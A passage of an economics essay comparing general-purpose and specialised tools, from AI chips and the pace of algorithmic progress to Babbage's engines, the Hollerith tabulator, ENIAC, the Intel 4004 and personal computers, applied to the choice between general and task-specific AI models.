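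Volume is no longer an obstacle for the largest buyers. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's chief executive told investors the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million a year, though the figure may include chips from other makers. The highest break-even volume in the table is one million. That volume depends on the fixed cost divided by the cost of making one chip, and AI chips cost far more than $50 to make. In a hypothetical case where the design costs $500 million and each chip costs $5,000 to make, the ratio is 100,000, compared with 600,000 in the original calculation, so every volume in the table would be one-sixth as large.

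Computing has fragmented less than you might expect from these numbers. Amazon and Alphabet still use Nvidia's graphics processors widely, and these processors can do much more than run neural networks. Nvidia has also built some of the specialisation into them. As The Next Platform explains, it added circuits for deep learning to its Volta generation, so one product could serve both scientific simulations and AI. Cloud companies also rent out specialised chips by the hour, so customers who could never order 15,000 of them can still use them.

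Meanwhile, the work that runs on these chips has become much more general. Google's argument for the first TPU rested heavily on one use, voice search. Later TPUs run general-purpose language models, which need only the few kinds of calculation that the chip does well. A small company that sorts its email with such a model benefits from specialised hardware, even though its market is too small to justify a chip of its own. Specialised chips have therefore made general-purpose models cheaper.

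Designers could specialise further by building a chip that runs only one type of neural network, or even a chip with a single model's weights fixed in its circuits. The saving per answer might be large, but a chip with fixed weights becomes obsolete when its model does, even if its circuits are still fast. If customers move to a new model after a year, the designer has a year to recover the whole fixed cost.

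### Applying the model to AI models

The same reasoning applies to AI, with a general-purpose model in place of the universal processor and a model trained from scratch for one task in place of the specialised chip. The rate r is then how fast general models improve. Specialised chips became attractive because r fell, but for general AI models r has risen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that after April 2024 the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years.

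Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how much of this progress comes from better methods instead of more computation. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share a training method but differ in size, which shows what extra computation buys on its own. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time training computation grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. The best models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computation could not explain. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

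e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The training computation needed to reach a given capability fell about 6-fold a year. This estimate is based on only 12 LLaMA models, and the plausible range is from no improvement to 50-fold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests an even higher figure, but according to a reply, that result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

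Developers also say that methods play a large role. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though computation remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

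Suppose a general model would need ten times as much training computation to match a task-specific model at its task. If methods improve 6-fold a year and the general developer's budget stays the same, the advantage lasts about 15 months. A 2-fold advantage lasts less than five months. If methods improve 50-fold a year, the 10-fold advantage lasts seven months, and if they don't improve at all, it lasts indefinitely. General developers have also been increasing their budgets, which shortens all these periods.

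This calculation assumes that progress on benchmarks carries over to the task in question. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Gains in algebra may do little to help a language model overtake a specialised model that predicts the failure of a particular pump from its vibrations.

### Where the analogy with chips fails

Unlike a finished chip, a specialised model can be retrained from scratch with newer methods, though it may not get their full benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design that sends each input through only part of the network makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000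 times larger. If that pattern is common, small models trained from scratch will fall behind large general ones even when their developers keep up with the research.

An adapted model avoids most of this problem, because its owner can rebuild it on each new general model. The mail-order company would keep its labelled emails and tests, and repeat the fine-tuning when a better base model appears. The adapted model then gains the improvements that would have made a specialised chip obsolete, so in the chip model's terms P_s rises along with P_u. The owner still needs to know whether adaptation adds enough to each new base model to be worth its cost, and the gain may shrink as the base models get better.

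Fast progress still makes specialising more expensive, because it turns a one-time cost into a recurring one. In the earlier example, a distilled model paid for itself after about 28 million calls. If the owner has to repeat the distillation every six months to keep up, the task needs about 150,000 calls a day to break even, or more than 900,000 if the owner has to repeat it every month.

Some tasks don't need such repetition. Once a small model puts nearly every email in the right folder, a better base model can barely improve its accuracy, and only the price of the general model matters. The small model, already built and paid for, would keep saving money until that price fell from $2 to $0.20 per 1,000 calls.

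## Historical cases: from calculating machines to the business computer

In the break-even model for chips, buyers know what their task is and how often they will do it. The people who paid for early calculating machines and computers often had to guess at both. Some specialised machines worked but had almost no customers, while others started an industry. The US military provided much of the early funding for general-purpose electronic computers, years before businesses became their largest market.

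### Babbage's Difference Engine

In the early nineteenth century, navigators, astronomers and insurers looked up logarithms and similar numbers in printed tables. People calculated these tables by hand and made mistakes. In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Difference Engine, a machine to calculate the tables using only addition and then print them.

Cubes show how the method works. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37. Those differences differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6. This last difference is the same for all consecutive cubes. To find the next cube, add 6 to 18 to get 24, add 24 to 37 to get 61, and add 61 to 64 to get 125. The engine would hold each number on a column of toothed wheels and repeat the additions for every entry. Logarithms don't follow such a rule, but a polynomial, which does, matches them closely over a short stretch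 of the table. The operator then sets new starting numbers for the next stretch.

The state had an economic reason for paying. In 1823 the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Babbage that the government rarely funded inventions, because a good one would earn its reward from sales. He made an exception because the tables were valuable to shipping but nobody could expect to profit from selling them. This account comes from Nicolas's *Statement Relative to the Difference Engine*, which drew on Babbage's own papers. Babbage expected to finish in two or three years at a cost of £3,000 to £5,000.

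Work on the Difference Engine stopped in 1833 after a dispute with the engineer, Joseph Clement. By then the government had committed £15,288 to engineering, and it spent another £2,190 on buildings, according to Roberts's *Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1*. The total would have bought 22 new steam locomotives, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*.

In 1842 a new government asked two leading astronomers whether to continue. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, called the engines "useless", according to the Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy*. John Herschel, a friend of Babbage, expected considerable benefits to science but advised weighing them against the further cost, perhaps £16,000. The government chose to save the money. Babbage's son, H. P. Babbage, later wrote in *The Analytical Engine* that he thought about £500 would have completed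 the calculating part. That figure leaves out the printer, but the gap between the two still suggests that nobody had a reliable estimate.

Critics also doubted that the world needed new tables, since the existing ones seemed accurate enough. Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, adds that the machine would have done only the last stage of the work. People would still have had to calculate widely spaced values and the starting differences by hand before the engine could fill in the entries between those values. Wilkes, a computer pioneer who made tables in the 1930s, thinks the government was right to stop.

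Babbage had wider hopes for the machine than his funders did. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, finds that Babbage's earliest papers dwell on the new mathematics it might make possible, such as solving equations by stepping through values until the result reached zero. The public case for the engine rested mostly on errors in tables. This argument was easier to explain to a government, but it left the project vulnerable once experts said the existing tables were good enough.

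### A working machine without a market

Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, and his son Edvard built a working difference engine, which showed that the idea was sound. They sold one engine to an observatory in Albany, New York, for £1,000, and the British government ordered another for its General Register Office, which used it for life tables published in 1864. That machine was unreliable, and the office did not get the savings it had hoped for. Both Scheutzes died bankrupt, according to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*.

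Georg had at first guessed that one engine would be enough for the whole world. He was nearly right, because once someone has calculated a table of logarithms, printers can copy it for everyone who needs it. Demand for tables could therefore be large while demand for machines to calculate them stayed tiny, which left almost no buyers to share the cost of the design.

### The Analytical Engine

Babbage conceived a far more general machine in 1834, while work on the first was suspended. The Analytical Engine had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" for arithmetic. Punched cards specified which operation to perform and which numbers to use, and the machine could follow either of two courses of action depending on a result. A user would change its task by changing the cards.

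Wilkes explains that a general machine posed a different kind of design problem from a machine for square roots, whose designer knows the steps in advance and can build them in. The designer of a general machine doesn't know what the first user will want, and so has to provide a small set of basic operations from which users can assemble any calculation. Babbage worked this out for arithmetic, but he never settled how users would tell the engine to repeat a group of steps.

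The specialised engine was also out of date before it was finished. In 1836 Babbage told the government that his new general-purpose engine "completely supersedes" it, and that finishing it would probably cost more than building a new difference engine from the simpler parts he had since devised. Buyers of specialised chips face the same risk of obsolescence.

No one funded the Analytical Engine, but Babbage never asked the state to pay for it, so this is weak evidence about demand for general-purpose machines. In an 1852 letter reprinted in *Difference Engine No. II* (Babbage, 1864), he wrote that the design was not mature enough for anyone else to attempt. He offered an improved difference engine instead, and the government turned it down as "indefinitely expensive".

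A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science carefully assessed the general engine in 1878, seven years after Babbage's death. Ptak (2019) reproduces most of its report. One member was William Farr, whose life tables the Scheutz engine had helped to calculate. The committee doubted that anyone would build the engine for less than £10,000 and would not have been surprised if it cost three or four times as much. It thought the engine could do calculations that no human could complete, such as solving large sets of equations.

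The committee also observed that engineers usually narrow a machine's job, and that each added way of adjusting it makes it less suited to any one task. It expected a difference engine to keep its advantage on the tables that suited it. It suggested giving up some generality and turning part of the design into a better multiplying machine, which public and private offices badly wanted.

### Specialised machines that paid

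Offices did turn out to be the better market. The US Census Office was one of the first large customers for automatic counting, because its clerks had taken until 1887 to finish tabulating the 1880 census. For the 1890 census, it leased machines from Herman Hollerith, a former employee. Clerks punched a card for each person, and metal pins passed through the holes to complete electric circuits that moved the counting dials.

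An operator could process about 7,000 cards a day, at least ten times as many as by hand, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census*. Processing all 60 million cards once therefore took about 8,600 operator-days instead of at least 86,000. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) puts the saving in processing costs at $5 million. Estimates of the time saved range from six weeks to three years.

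Unlike a table of logarithms, a census has to be counted afresh each time, and no country can use another's results. Austria and Russia used Hollerith's machines for their own censuses, and private businesses ordered them too. Hollerith used his census income to found a company in 1896, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and after several mergers it became IBM.

High volume also made it practical for the largest customer to build its own machines instead of renting them. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*, the government decided to develop its own machines when Hollerith raised his rents for the 1900 census, and its engineers produced a better one. The email provider in the earlier example would build its own classifier for the same reason.

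Office calculators had an even steadier market, because businesses add up figures every day. One manufacturer, Felt & Tarrant of Chicago, bought the Albany observatory's disused Scheutz engine in 1924 and put it in the company museum.

Table makers eventually got their machine from the office market too. In the 1930s L. J. Comrie, the head of Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, found that an accounting machine made by the National company could do the Difference Engine's job. Wilkes describes how it could also calculate the differences from a finished table, which exposed errors that readers would otherwise miss. Metal cams fixed the machine's sequence of operations in advance, so it was not a general computer. But accountants and table makers could both use it, so the table makers did not have to pay for a design of their own.

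### ENIAC and the cost of changing the task

During the Second World War, the US Army needed firing tables, which gunners used to aim for a given range, shell and wind. Each table required thousands of trajectories, and a person with a desk calculator could take a day or more to compute a single trajectory. The Army paid John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, at the University of Pennsylvania, to build an electronic machine that would compute one in about half a minute.

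ENIAC's builders finished it in 1945, after the fighting had ended, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. It could do this because its design was general in principle, with separate electronic units for adding, multiplying and storing numbers that operators could connect in different ways. For each new problem, they plugged in cables and set switches by hand, which could take days. This mattered little for firing tables, where one set-up served for thousands of trajectories, but it made ENIAC inefficient for short, varied problems.

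A stored-program computer avoids this rewiring. In 1948 engineers converted ENIAC to a restricted form of stored-program operation, with instructions set on banks of switches. The change made it about six times slower but cut the time to prepare a new problem from days to hours.

Whether this trade saves time depends on the length of the problem. If rewiring takes 48 hours and setting the switches takes three, a problem that needs h hours of computing at the original speed takes 48 + h hours on the old machine and 3 + 6h on the new one. The two totals are equal when h is nine. Shorter problems finish sooner on the new, slower machine, while longer ones, such as a firing table that runs for weeks, finish sooner on the old one. Later computers, designed from the start to run stored programs, did not lose as much speed.

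### Why inventors of general tools miss their best uses

The Army knew exactly what it wanted from ENIAC's builders. Most of the money later spent on computers came from businesses keeping accounts, managing stock and billing customers, none of which the Army had been paying for. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, argues that this pattern is common because the knowledge an inventor needs is scattered across the economy. Engineers who know what they can build and businesses that know what they need may not know enough about each other to invest.

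Bresnahan expresses this with a probability, k. Suppose that someone is considering whether to invent a tool, A, which would be more valuable in combination with another invention, B, that doesn't exist yet. The inventor's expected gain is

V(A) − r + λ × V(A,B) × k

where V(A) is what A would earn by itself, r is the cost of the research, V(A,B) is the extra value of combining the two, and λ is the first inventor's share of that extra value. The probability k measures how confident the inventor can be that B will turn up and work well with A.

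In an invented example, a computer costs $10 million to develop and would earn $8 million from scientists. Using it for business records would create another $20 million in value, of which the inventor would receive a quarter. If the inventor were certain of this use, the expected gain would be 8 − 10 + 5, or $3 million. If k, the probability the inventor assigns to this use, is only 0.2, the business use adds just $1 million to the expected return. The inventor then expects to lose $1 million and doesn't build the computer, even though its total value would exceed its development cost.

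Giving the first inventor a larger share, for instance through a broader patent, can get the computer built but block its best use. With three quarters of the $20 million, the first inventor would expect to gain $1 million even at k = 0.2, although a larger share does not help if k is zero. Suppose that adapting the computer to business records costs someone else another $10 million and earns only $2 million by itself. This second inventor would gain $7 million with three quarters of the extra value but lose $3 million with one quarter, and so would not adapt it.

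A customer with a narrow but urgent need can break the deadlock. If the military values the computer at $12 million, building it pays even when k is zero. Once the computer is on the market, businesses can estimate its value better because they can inspect it instead of trying to imagine it. Bresnahan calls this better estimate K and assumes that it is usually higher than k.

### The circuitous route

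Bresnahan calls the resulting path a "circuitous route" with three parts: inversion, decentralisation and acceleration. Inversion means that the first market is a narrow and only moderately valuable use, and the more valuable uses come later. Decentralisation means that other inventors find those better uses without prior coordination. Acceleration follows once people recognise that the tool is general, because each new use then raises the return on improving it, the loop that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

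Two other routes can lead to a general-purpose tool. In a "planned initiative", a company builds a general tool first and counts on others to find uses for it, which requires good knowledge of many industries. In "technological convergence", several industries solve their own problems separately until somebody notices that the solutions share a common part and sells that part to all of them.

Convergence affects the choice between general and specialised tools because inventors can learn from specialised tools where a general one would sell. Suppose that a general tool costs $50 million to develop and could earn $4 million from each of 20 industries. An inventor who can identify only ten of them expects $40 million and doesn't go ahead. Eight industries then build cheaper, specialised tools for themselves. The inventor can now identify those eight and, as before, half of the other twelve.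 Those 14 industries would bring in $56 million, which is more than the development cost. The example assumes, as Bresnahan's formula does, that an industry with its own tool would still pay the full $4 million for a better one, which is optimistic if the old tool works well.

General language models resemble this case more than they resemble ENIAC. Developers had already built separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions, so several of the uses were known before one model covered them all.

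### From scientific computing to IBM

In Bresnahan's account, the scientists and engineers who built the first electronic computers had a high k, because they knew both the calculations they wanted and the machines that might do them. Many people also predicted that computers would be useful for everything, but he gives these predictions little weight because they were too vague for anyone to build from.

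IBM's experience shows that knowing the business market did not necessarily lead a company to develop a business computer. IBM was already selling data-processing equipment to businesses in the 1930s, but it put most of its research into mechanical and electromechanical devices. It built a large calculator with Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist, after the calculator company Monroe turned him down. That machine applied IBM's existing technology to physics, so it did little to prepare IBM for electronic computing in business.

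In the late 1940s, after ENIAC had shown what electronics could do, the Census Bureau commissioned UNIVAC I from Eckert and Mauchly. The new computer tabulated 4,000 items a minute, only twice as many as the specialised electromechanical machines, but its stored programs meant it could also do other work. The order fits Bresnahan's claim that a working machine spreads knowledge, though it also suggests that a customer with an enormous data-processing job could see the computer's use well before IBM acted on it.

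IBM recognised the computer's business potential from about 1951, and many other companies also entered the market. They could do so partly because the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the stored-program design open to everyone, and because Eckert and Mauchly did not end up with a controlling patent on it. The first inventors therefore received a small share of the later value, leaving more for companies that adapted the computer to business.

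IBM won this race with a planned initiative. By then it could combine public knowledge of computers with its own knowledge of office work. It sold processors, storage, software and support that worked together, and left customers to develop many of the applications. A company could start with a program that recorded who owed it money, then add one that helped decide whom to give credit. If the experiment worked, the company could move to a larger IBM computer without losing its investment in the programs. A general-purpose machine still needed a lot of specialised work, but much of it could now be done in software.

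The minicomputer, a smaller computer sold mainly to laboratories and engineers, needed no such detour. Technical people sold it to other technical people, who understood what it could do. Its makers didn't need a large organisation like IBM's to learn about customers, so competitors could enter the market more easily. Bresnahan argues from this contrast that the obstacle in business computing was a lack of knowledge about its uses, since both kinds of computer relied on much the same technology.

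He finds the circuitous route again in the personal computer and the internet. Banks, publishers and technology companies spent more than a decade trying to build online services for the public. They knew such services would be valuable, but they didn't know which combination of shopping, news and messages would attract enough people. Meanwhile, a physics laboratory paid for the World Wide Web so researchers could share data. Once ordinary users had browsers, a company such as FedEx could put parcel tracking online without negotiating with the owner of a closed network.

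### How much six cases can establish

Bresnahan examines six cases from computing. Three followed circuitous routes, and in the other three someone knew enough to aim at the main market from the start. He admits that he looked for missing knowledge where he expected to find it, and he includes the three direct cases as a check. The comparison is useful but small, and the cases are not independent, since the internet built on both business computing and the personal computer. He infers k from what people said and did at the time rather than measuring it, and it is easy to judge whether a use was foreseeable once its success is known.

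The cases show that a general tool can be built without anyone foreseeing its best uses, and that a buyer with one narrow task may pay for it. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because all six technologies became large industries. An investor deciding whether to fund a general tool would also want to know how many such tools never found a second use, and historians have written less about those.

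Babbage's engines are a rare well-documented failure, but it is hard to tell how much demand mattered. The quarrel with Clement, the interrupted funding and the changing designs would have endangered the project even if demand had been strong. The Scheutz engines are better evidence of the effect of demand, because they worked well enough to produce tables and their makers still found only two buyers.

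## Historical cases: from the calculator chip to the personal computer

Like the first electronic computers, the first commercial microprocessor (a computer's central processing unit on a single chip) began with a customer's narrow need. In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel, then less than a year old, to make the chips for a new line of machines. Intel's founders wanted to sell memory chips but took on custom work to bring in cash while computer makers tried out the memory.

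### What Busicom asked for

Busicom built calculators that other companies, such as NCR in the United States, sold under their own names, and those companies kept asking for changes. Redesigning the circuits for each model was slow, so in 1968 Busicom engineer Masatoshi Shima designed a calculator controlled by a program in read-only memory. Shima recalls in the IEEE History Center's *Masatoshi Shima, Electrical Engineer* (1994) that Busicom wanted Intel's chips to work in billing machines, bank tellers' machines and cash registers as well as calculators. Busicom already wanted somewhat general chips, though only for machines that do office arithmetic.

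Accounts of the order range from seven to 13 chips. Shima remembers proposing seven kinds in June 1969, and Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, the four engineers behind the chip Intel eventually made, also list seven. Cass (2018), in *Chip Hall of Fame*, counts eight but describes only seven. Hoff, the Intel manager assigned to help the Japanese engineers, remembers "ten or twelve" by the time the family was complete, in the Computer History Museum's *Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor on their contributions to the Intel 4004* (2006). Aspray (1997), in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, gives 12 for the version Shima had ready that October. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *4-bit microprocessor (Intel, U.S.A.)* (2019) gives 13, for calculators with different specifications. The low numbers count the designs in the first proposal, while the high ones seem to include chips for further models or later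 changes.

### Why Hoff proposed a programmable processor

Hoff had no design responsibility for the project, but he was curious about the plans and soon doubted that Intel could carry them out. Robert Noyce, Intel's president, later recalled having only four or five circuit designers. If each chip took one designer a year, seven chips would have occupied five designers for almost a year and a half, leaving nobody to work on memory.

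Packaging was another problem. Busicom's chips needed 40 metal leads to connect them to one another, and Hoff's colleagues told him that a 40-lead package would cost about $5. The target price was around $6 per chip, which left about $1 for everything else.

Hoff also thought the calculator was too complicated. He had been using a PDP-8, a small computer that did a lot with a few simple instructions and a large program. Busicom's design had circuits for complex operations, such as adding two 16-digit numbers, and separate chips to run the printer and the keyboard. Hoff proposed a processor that would handle one digit at a time and leave the rest to a program. To add 4,725 and 1,386, it would add 5 and 6, store a 1, carry a 1 to the next column and repeat. The target was 80 microseconds per digit, so a 16-digit addition would take just over a thousandth of a second. Between calculations, the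 same processor could check the keyboard.

This reduced the order to four chips for Intel to design: a read-only memory for the program, a memory for data, a simple chip that provided extra output connections, and the processor, called the 4004. The finished calculator contained ten chips because it used several copies of the other three. All four designs also fitted in cheap 16-lead packages.

Shima objected that the longer programs would need expensive extra memory, and that Hoff's outline had no good way to do decimal arithmetic or keep time with the printer. He and Stan Mazor, an Intel engineer, spent the autumn solving such problems. Mazor wrote a 20-byte program that let the simple processor carry out complex instructions like those in Busicom's design. Shima added an instruction that checked a signal from outside the chip, such as the printer's timing pulse. His detailed knowledge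 of calculators helped make the general-purpose processor practical.

Busicom's managers chose Intel's programmable version in October 1969. For the small calculators it made in high volume at another factory, however, the company hired a different chip maker, Mostek, to produce fixed circuits. By 1970 Mostek had fitted a whole calculator's logic onto one specialised chip. Busicom therefore bought specialised chips for a single product with large sales and programmable ones for a varied range, which is consistent with the break-even model.

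Noyce and Hoff later argued that the whole industry faced Intel's problem. As chips grew more complex, each design suited fewer products, so fewer buyers shared its cost. Noyce recalled that people at an earlier employer had concluded the industry would need ten new designs a day, when one took a year. Aspray accepts the problem but not their conclusion that the microprocessor was a necessary invention, since they mentioned alternatives, such as using computers to design chips faster.

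### Who paid, and who got the right to sell

Busicom commissioned a general-purpose processor, but accounts differ on how much it paid for the design. Shima remembers a fee of $100,000. Hoff remembers about $60,000, to be reduced if Intel sold the chips to others, and believes Busicom never paid any of it. Aspray found that Tadashi Sasaki, a manager at the rival calculator maker Sharp, had secretly given Busicom 40 million yen for the project, about $110,000 at the time. Whatever Busicom paid, its order gave Intel a reason to build a processor it had not planned to make.

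Hoff thought the processor's generality was worth little to Busicom itself, beyond having fewer designs to manufacture, each in larger numbers. Shima saw more value in it. By changing the program, he let users type up to eight keystrokes while the calculator was printing. Customers liked this feature, which would previously have needed extra circuits.

The contract gave Busicom exclusive rights to the chips. This disappointed Hoff, but Intel's marketing staff told him the project would not have gone ahead otherwise. In 1971, a price war among calculator makers left Busicom short of money, and it asked Intel for cheaper chips. Hoff and Federico Faggin, who had led the detailed design since April 1970, urged their managers to demand in return the right to sell the chips to other customers. Faggin and colleagues date the resulting agreement to May 1971, while EEJournal's *Say Happy 50th Birthday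 to the Microprocessor, Part 2* dates it to late September. Aspray describes an agreement reached in two stages, the first of which excluded sales to other calculator makers. This may explain part of the difference.

Two other early processors suggest how much these rights mattered. Garrett AiResearch built a six-part chip set for the US Navy's F-14 fighter in 1970, but it was secret until 1997. Four-Phase Systems had been shipping a processor since 1969, but only inside data terminals. According to Microprocessor Report (2006), neither was ever sold separately, so outsiders could not find new uses for them as they did for the 4004.

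Even with the rights, Intel hesitated. One of its marketers reasoned that the industry sold 20,000 minicomputers, that a latecomer might win 10% of those sales, and that 2,000 chips were not worth the trouble. This assumed that a computer on a chip would sell only to people who already bought computers. But when customers asked Noyce for custom circuits and he asked why they didn't buy a computer and program it instead, they always said it would cost too much. By 1972 Intel was selling the 4004 for $60, or $30 each in batches of 100.

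Intel launched the 4004 in November 1971 after its new head of marketing, Ed Gelbach, pushed for it. The company was persuaded partly by the argument that every processor would need memory chips, its main business. The first buyers were mostly companies outside computing whose products sold in small numbers. They put the 4004 into fuel pumps, traffic controllers and blood analysers, according to Faggin (2001), in *The Birth of the Microprocessor*. Faggin found that customers who knew more about computers were less interested. Together, these markets could support one processor, although each was too small to support its own chip design.

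Intel also had to teach circuit designers to write programs, and for a while it spent more on manuals than it earned from microprocessors. It recovered some of that cost by selling design tools, which were more profitable than the processors for the first few years.

### The personal computer and the programs that sold it

Hoff and Mazor expected processors to go into machines such as lifts, and could not see why anyone would want a computer at home. Their doubts were reasonable at early-1970s prices. Printers and storage cost thousands of dollars, so saving about $70 by choosing a microprocessor made little sense when conventional circuits were at least ten times as fast. Memory was also expensive. A small computer board with a 4004 and all the memory it could hold cost about $2,400.

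A second custom order led more directly to the personal computer. Intel designed the 8008 for a company that made computer terminals, but the company never used the chip, and Intel sold it to other customers instead. Its successor, the 8080, went into the Altair, a kit for hobbyists that started the commercial market for personal computers in 1975.

The people who built that market disagreed about its future. Bresnahan, who treats the personal computer as another "circuitous route", quotes their writing from the time. In 1977 Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, described the typical user as an enthusiast who would help develop the technology. Ed Roberts, who made the Altair, expected most growth to come from small firms keeping accounts and tracking stock. In 1978 Apple advertised the Apple II for games, teaching, household budgets and, with parts not yet available, burglar alarms and heating.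 The company behind CP/M, an operating system that ran on many brands of computer, left others to work out what the machines were for.

The Apple II's design reflected Apple's expectations. It had colour, which appealed to game developers, but its screen fitted only 40 characters on a line, about half the width of a typed page. This was enough for games but made it awkward to work on letters or tables of figures.

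Outsiders found the office market for personal computers. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for these machines, appeared in 1979. When a manager changed one price in its grid of numbers and formulas, every total that depended on that price changed too. Its inventor had accounting work in mind from the start. Michael Shrayer wrote Electric Pencil, the first word processor for personal computers, to print manuals for the programming tools he was selling. Seymour Rubenstein's company then took most of Electric Pencil's customers with WordStar, a word processor aimed at office users.

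None of these people had founded a computer company. They could enter the market because Apple and the makers of CP/M machines let anyone write software for their computers. Some founders would have preferred closed systems, but their companies were too small to write software for every use themselves. By then people owned hundreds of thousands of these computers, so a programmer could reach a large market without building or selling a machine.

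### Dedicated machines that lost

Many offices already had dedicated word processors, with a keyboard, a screen, storage and a printer. Because these machines needed almost the same parts as a personal computer, limiting them to typing saved little on hardware.

An invented example shows why the number of tasks mattered. A personal computer with a printer costs $4,000 and each program costs $400, while a dedicated machine for one task costs $3,000. An office that only types letters saves $1,400 by buying the dedicated machine. If it also does budgets, it needs either a second $3,000 machine or a second $400 program, so the personal computer is $1,200 cheaper overall.

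Wang Laboratories, a leading maker of office word processors, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992. It also sold minicomputers, which were losing customers to personal computers and workstations, so word processors alone do not explain its failure.

Lisp machines lost for a somewhat different reason. Lisp was the main programming language of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, and it ran slowly on ordinary computers, partly because a Lisp program has to keep checking whether each item is a number, a list or something else. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers whose circuits made these checks during the calculation. These machines ran Lisp faster, but they sold mainly to research laboratories and companies experimenting with AI. General-purpose workstations had far more buyers to pay for improvements, and by the late 1980s they ran Lisp well enough for much less money, along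 with everything else a laboratory needed. Low sales and fast-improving general-purpose competitors are the worst case for specialized hardware in the break-even model for chips.

### Special-purpose devices that lasted

Pocket calculators have survived, even though any phone can do the same sums. They are cheap, their batteries last for years, and the keys are always in the same place. Their limits are an advantage in school exams, where students could use a phone to look up the answers. Low prices depended on high sales volume, and Shima recalls that only three companies managed the move to very cheap, mass-market calculators. Busicom was not one of them and went bankrupt in 1974.

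Embedded controllers, the small computers inside other products, have continued to be used in far greater numbers than personal computer processors. Faggin and colleagues wrote in 1996 that manufacturers were making a few billion controllers a year for products such as microwave ovens and keyboards, compared with tens of millions of processors for personal computers. More than half of the controllers were still 4-bit devices about as capable as the 4004 and its companion chips. Such a device is enough for a microwave oven, which gains nothing from a processor faster than it needs to run a timer and read its buttons.

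However, these controllers are poor evidence for specialised processors, because most are programmable and the manufacturer specialises the product by installing a fixed program. By 1996 the Busicom calculator's processor, memory and connections would have cost about half a cent to manufacture. When a general design costs so little, a custom circuit saves almost nothing unless it is much faster or uses much less power.

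Word processors and microwave ovens both contained programmable chips, but only the word processor lost its market to the personal computer. A personal computer could do all of a word processor's work, but it lacked the hardware to heat food. Word processor owners also had other office work they could do with the same screen and keyboard, while oven owners had little reason to want other computing functions on an oven. Cost matters too, because someone buying a computer can still afford a $10 calculator.

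Some products were absorbed into general-purpose computers and later became separate again. Loukides notes that computers replaced disc players and stereo systems, and that companies then sold specialised network speakers to people who could already play music on a laptop. He misses the iPod, which held a large music library and did nothing else. Convenience can therefore support a dedicated product even when a general device can do the same job, though phones eventually replaced the iPod.

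### How far the comparison with AI holds

Computers and general-purpose AI models are general in different ways. A computer follows any program exactly, but somebody has to write the program first. An AI model will attempt almost any task a user can describe, though the user can't be sure how good the result will be.

This difference weakens the case for expecting general AI models to replace specialised ones as general-purpose computers replaced dedicated machines. A workstation could in principle run any program that a Lisp machine could, so replacement depended only on speed, price and whether somebody would write the software. A general AI model can't necessarily do everything a specialised one can. For example, a language model that lacks vibration data might never match a specialised system for pump failures, however cheap it becomes.

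The difference also affects how people learn about new uses. Anyone who watched VisiCalc recalculate a budget could be confident that another copy would do the same with other figures. An AI model that summarises one contract well may leave out an important clause in the next. Trying an AI model on a new task is much cheaper than writing VisiCalc was, so users will probably find possible uses faster. But they need many trials to show that a use is reliable, and a company with unusual documents may have to repeat the tests.

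Errors matter most in routine work. If a model calculates 10,000 payslips and gets 99.9% of them right, ten employees receive the wrong pay, and nobody knows which ten without checking. A payroll program can also contain errors, but once a programmer corrects a rule, it stays correct for everyone. A company can combine the two kinds of generality by having an AI model write and test the payroll program, then running the program every month without the model. This removes much of the cost of writing software, which was the computer's old disadvantage, while keeping the computer's exactness.

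The lesson about scarce designers applies well to AI. Intel had too few engineers to design a set of chips for every customer, and most companies have too few machine-learning specialists and too little data to train a model for every task. In both cases customers do the specialised work themselves. Busicom's engineers wrote programs instead of designing circuits, and an AI model's customers write instructions, collect examples and check results.

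Intel's marketer underestimated the microprocessor by counting existing computer sales, and Apple did not foresee how valuable its machine would be to offices. Someone who values a general AI model by the present market for translation software or chatbots could also underestimate its value, though these cases are not a reason to believe high forecasts.

Embedded controllers are a more limited guide to AI. General-purpose processors became so cheap that manufacturers could leave most of a chip's abilities unused, whereas a large AI model still costs a substantial amount to run. Until that cost becomes negligible, buyers have a stronger reason to specialise their AI models than oven makers had to specialise their chips.

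## Tests that compare general and specialised AI on the same task

Specialising an AI model only pays if the specialised version does the job better or more cheaply, and measuring the difference requires tests. Programming contests are among the best tests available because the problems are new each year, a computer grades the answers, and hundreds of people attempt the same problems under known rules.

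### Programming contests

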